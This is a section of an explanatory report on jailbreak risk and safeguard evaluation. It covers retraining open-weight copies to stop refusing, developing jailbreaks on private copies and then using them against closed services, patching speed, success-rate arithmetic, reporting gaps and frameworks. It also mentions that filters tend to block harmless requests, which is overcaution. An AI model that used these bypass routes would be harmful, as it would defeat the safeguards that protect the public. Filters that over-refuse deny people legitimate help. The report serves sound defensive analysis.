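An attacker who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model faces no bans, rate limits or monitoring from the provider, and can make as many attempts as the available computers allow. The attacker can also retrain the copy to stop refusing, as Panfilov and colleagues did with 22 models, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary.

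These copies can also weaken the protection of closed models. *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast, covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading systems. An attacker can search on a private copy, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine, and send only the finished jailbreak to the real service.

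### How patching changes the risk over time

A company that controls its service can lower p after release. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested methods that learn to block a jailbreak from a few examples. Two of them cut the success rate more than fifteenfold with only one example of each attack strategy. They were generally less effective against new variants, and refusals of harmless requests tended to rise.

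A fifteenfold reduction would lower a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. Patching therefore works better alongside bans, which make those extra attempts harder.

How quickly a company blocks new jailbreaks matters as much as how effective its safeguards are. If attackers take an average of 60 days to find a new universal jailbreak after the last one is blocked, a working jailbreak exists about 14% of the time when the company needs ten days to block each one, and less than 2% of the time when it needs one day. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and restricts access if it cannot bring a growing risk under control within a month. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after the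 safeguards failed completely. The developer therefore has enough time to respond, but only because the harm they modelled takes a novice weeks or months to carry out.

A company can block only the attacks it knows about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak they learn of, but that researchers often have no good way to report one. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each company takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a published p still applies or how long a known weakness has gone unfixed.

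Updates do not always lower p. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes after release that made the model's filter block far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic still intends the filter to block clearly harmful content, but a narrower safety margin could let through more requests that attackers have disguised as harmless. The success rate needs measuring again after such a change, even though the model is the same.

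### One success or the average rate

The same success rate can justify different release decisions, depending on how harm adds up. Suppose people make 100,000 independent attempts a year to get a certain kind of harmful answer.

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

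For insults or mildly bad advice, total harm is roughly the number of successful attempts times the harm of each, so the average success rate is the relevant measure. Ten successes in 100,000 attempts a year might be acceptable for a useful product. Cutting that rate tenfold would prevent nine harmful answers a year, and cutting it tenfold again would prevent fewer than one.

If a single answer could lead to mass deaths, the chance of at least one success matters much more. The first improvement still leaves that chance at 63%, and the second is worth more because it lowers it to 9.5%. A developer might release the model for general use at the first rate in the table but withhold its help with biological weapons even at the last rate. That decision would also depend on whether the answers were correct and useful.

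Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause major harm. Extra time per request then adds little to the total effort, and the harm may be done before the company releases a patch. When a project needs dozens of answers over several months, the company has many chances to notice and respond, even if attackers succeed at the same rate.

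According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that no tester had found a universal one. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of June after a review. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to block a release, and Anthropic is right about the rest of the industry, no company could release a comparable model.

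### Attacker effort in company frameworks and rules

Leading developers publish frameworks that set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists their main components: identifying serious risks, setting capability thresholds, testing whether a model has reached them, and adding safeguards when it has. The thresholds concern what the model can do, not how many attempts or how much money an attacker should need to get past the safeguards. Eight months earlier, the Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described methods for validating safeguards, and decisions about how much risk is acceptable, as work still in progress.

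The example safety case comes closest to setting a budget because it includes figures for the attacker's money and time, but those figures define which attackers the case covers. The developer passes or fails on expected harm, so a jailbreak that takes little money or time could be acceptable if it added little risk. Anthropic's severity scale also accounts for effort. A technique that needs months of specialist work gets the lowest score for how easily attackers can find it. But the scale applies to jailbreaks that someone has already found and doesn't set how hard a developer must search before release. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard does concern that search, since it covers known and easily discovered jailbreaks, but it doesn't define "easily" with a number.

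Public rules leave similar gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires extensive risk assessment and management for high-risk uses, but a general duty to manage risk does not specify how persistent an attacker to plan for. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, argues that AI lacks a common hazard scale and agreed safeguards for each level of risk. It would have federal agencies publish both within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

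A developer could easily meet a budget based on attempts alone without making a model much safer. A service could withstand 10,000 attempts in a test and still fail on the first use of a jailbreak developed on a private copy of the model. A budget in money or working time would cover that preparation, but it would need regular revision as automated attackers become cheaper and more capable. The test would also have to cover the whole service, including account bans, and state how many accounts the attacker can use.
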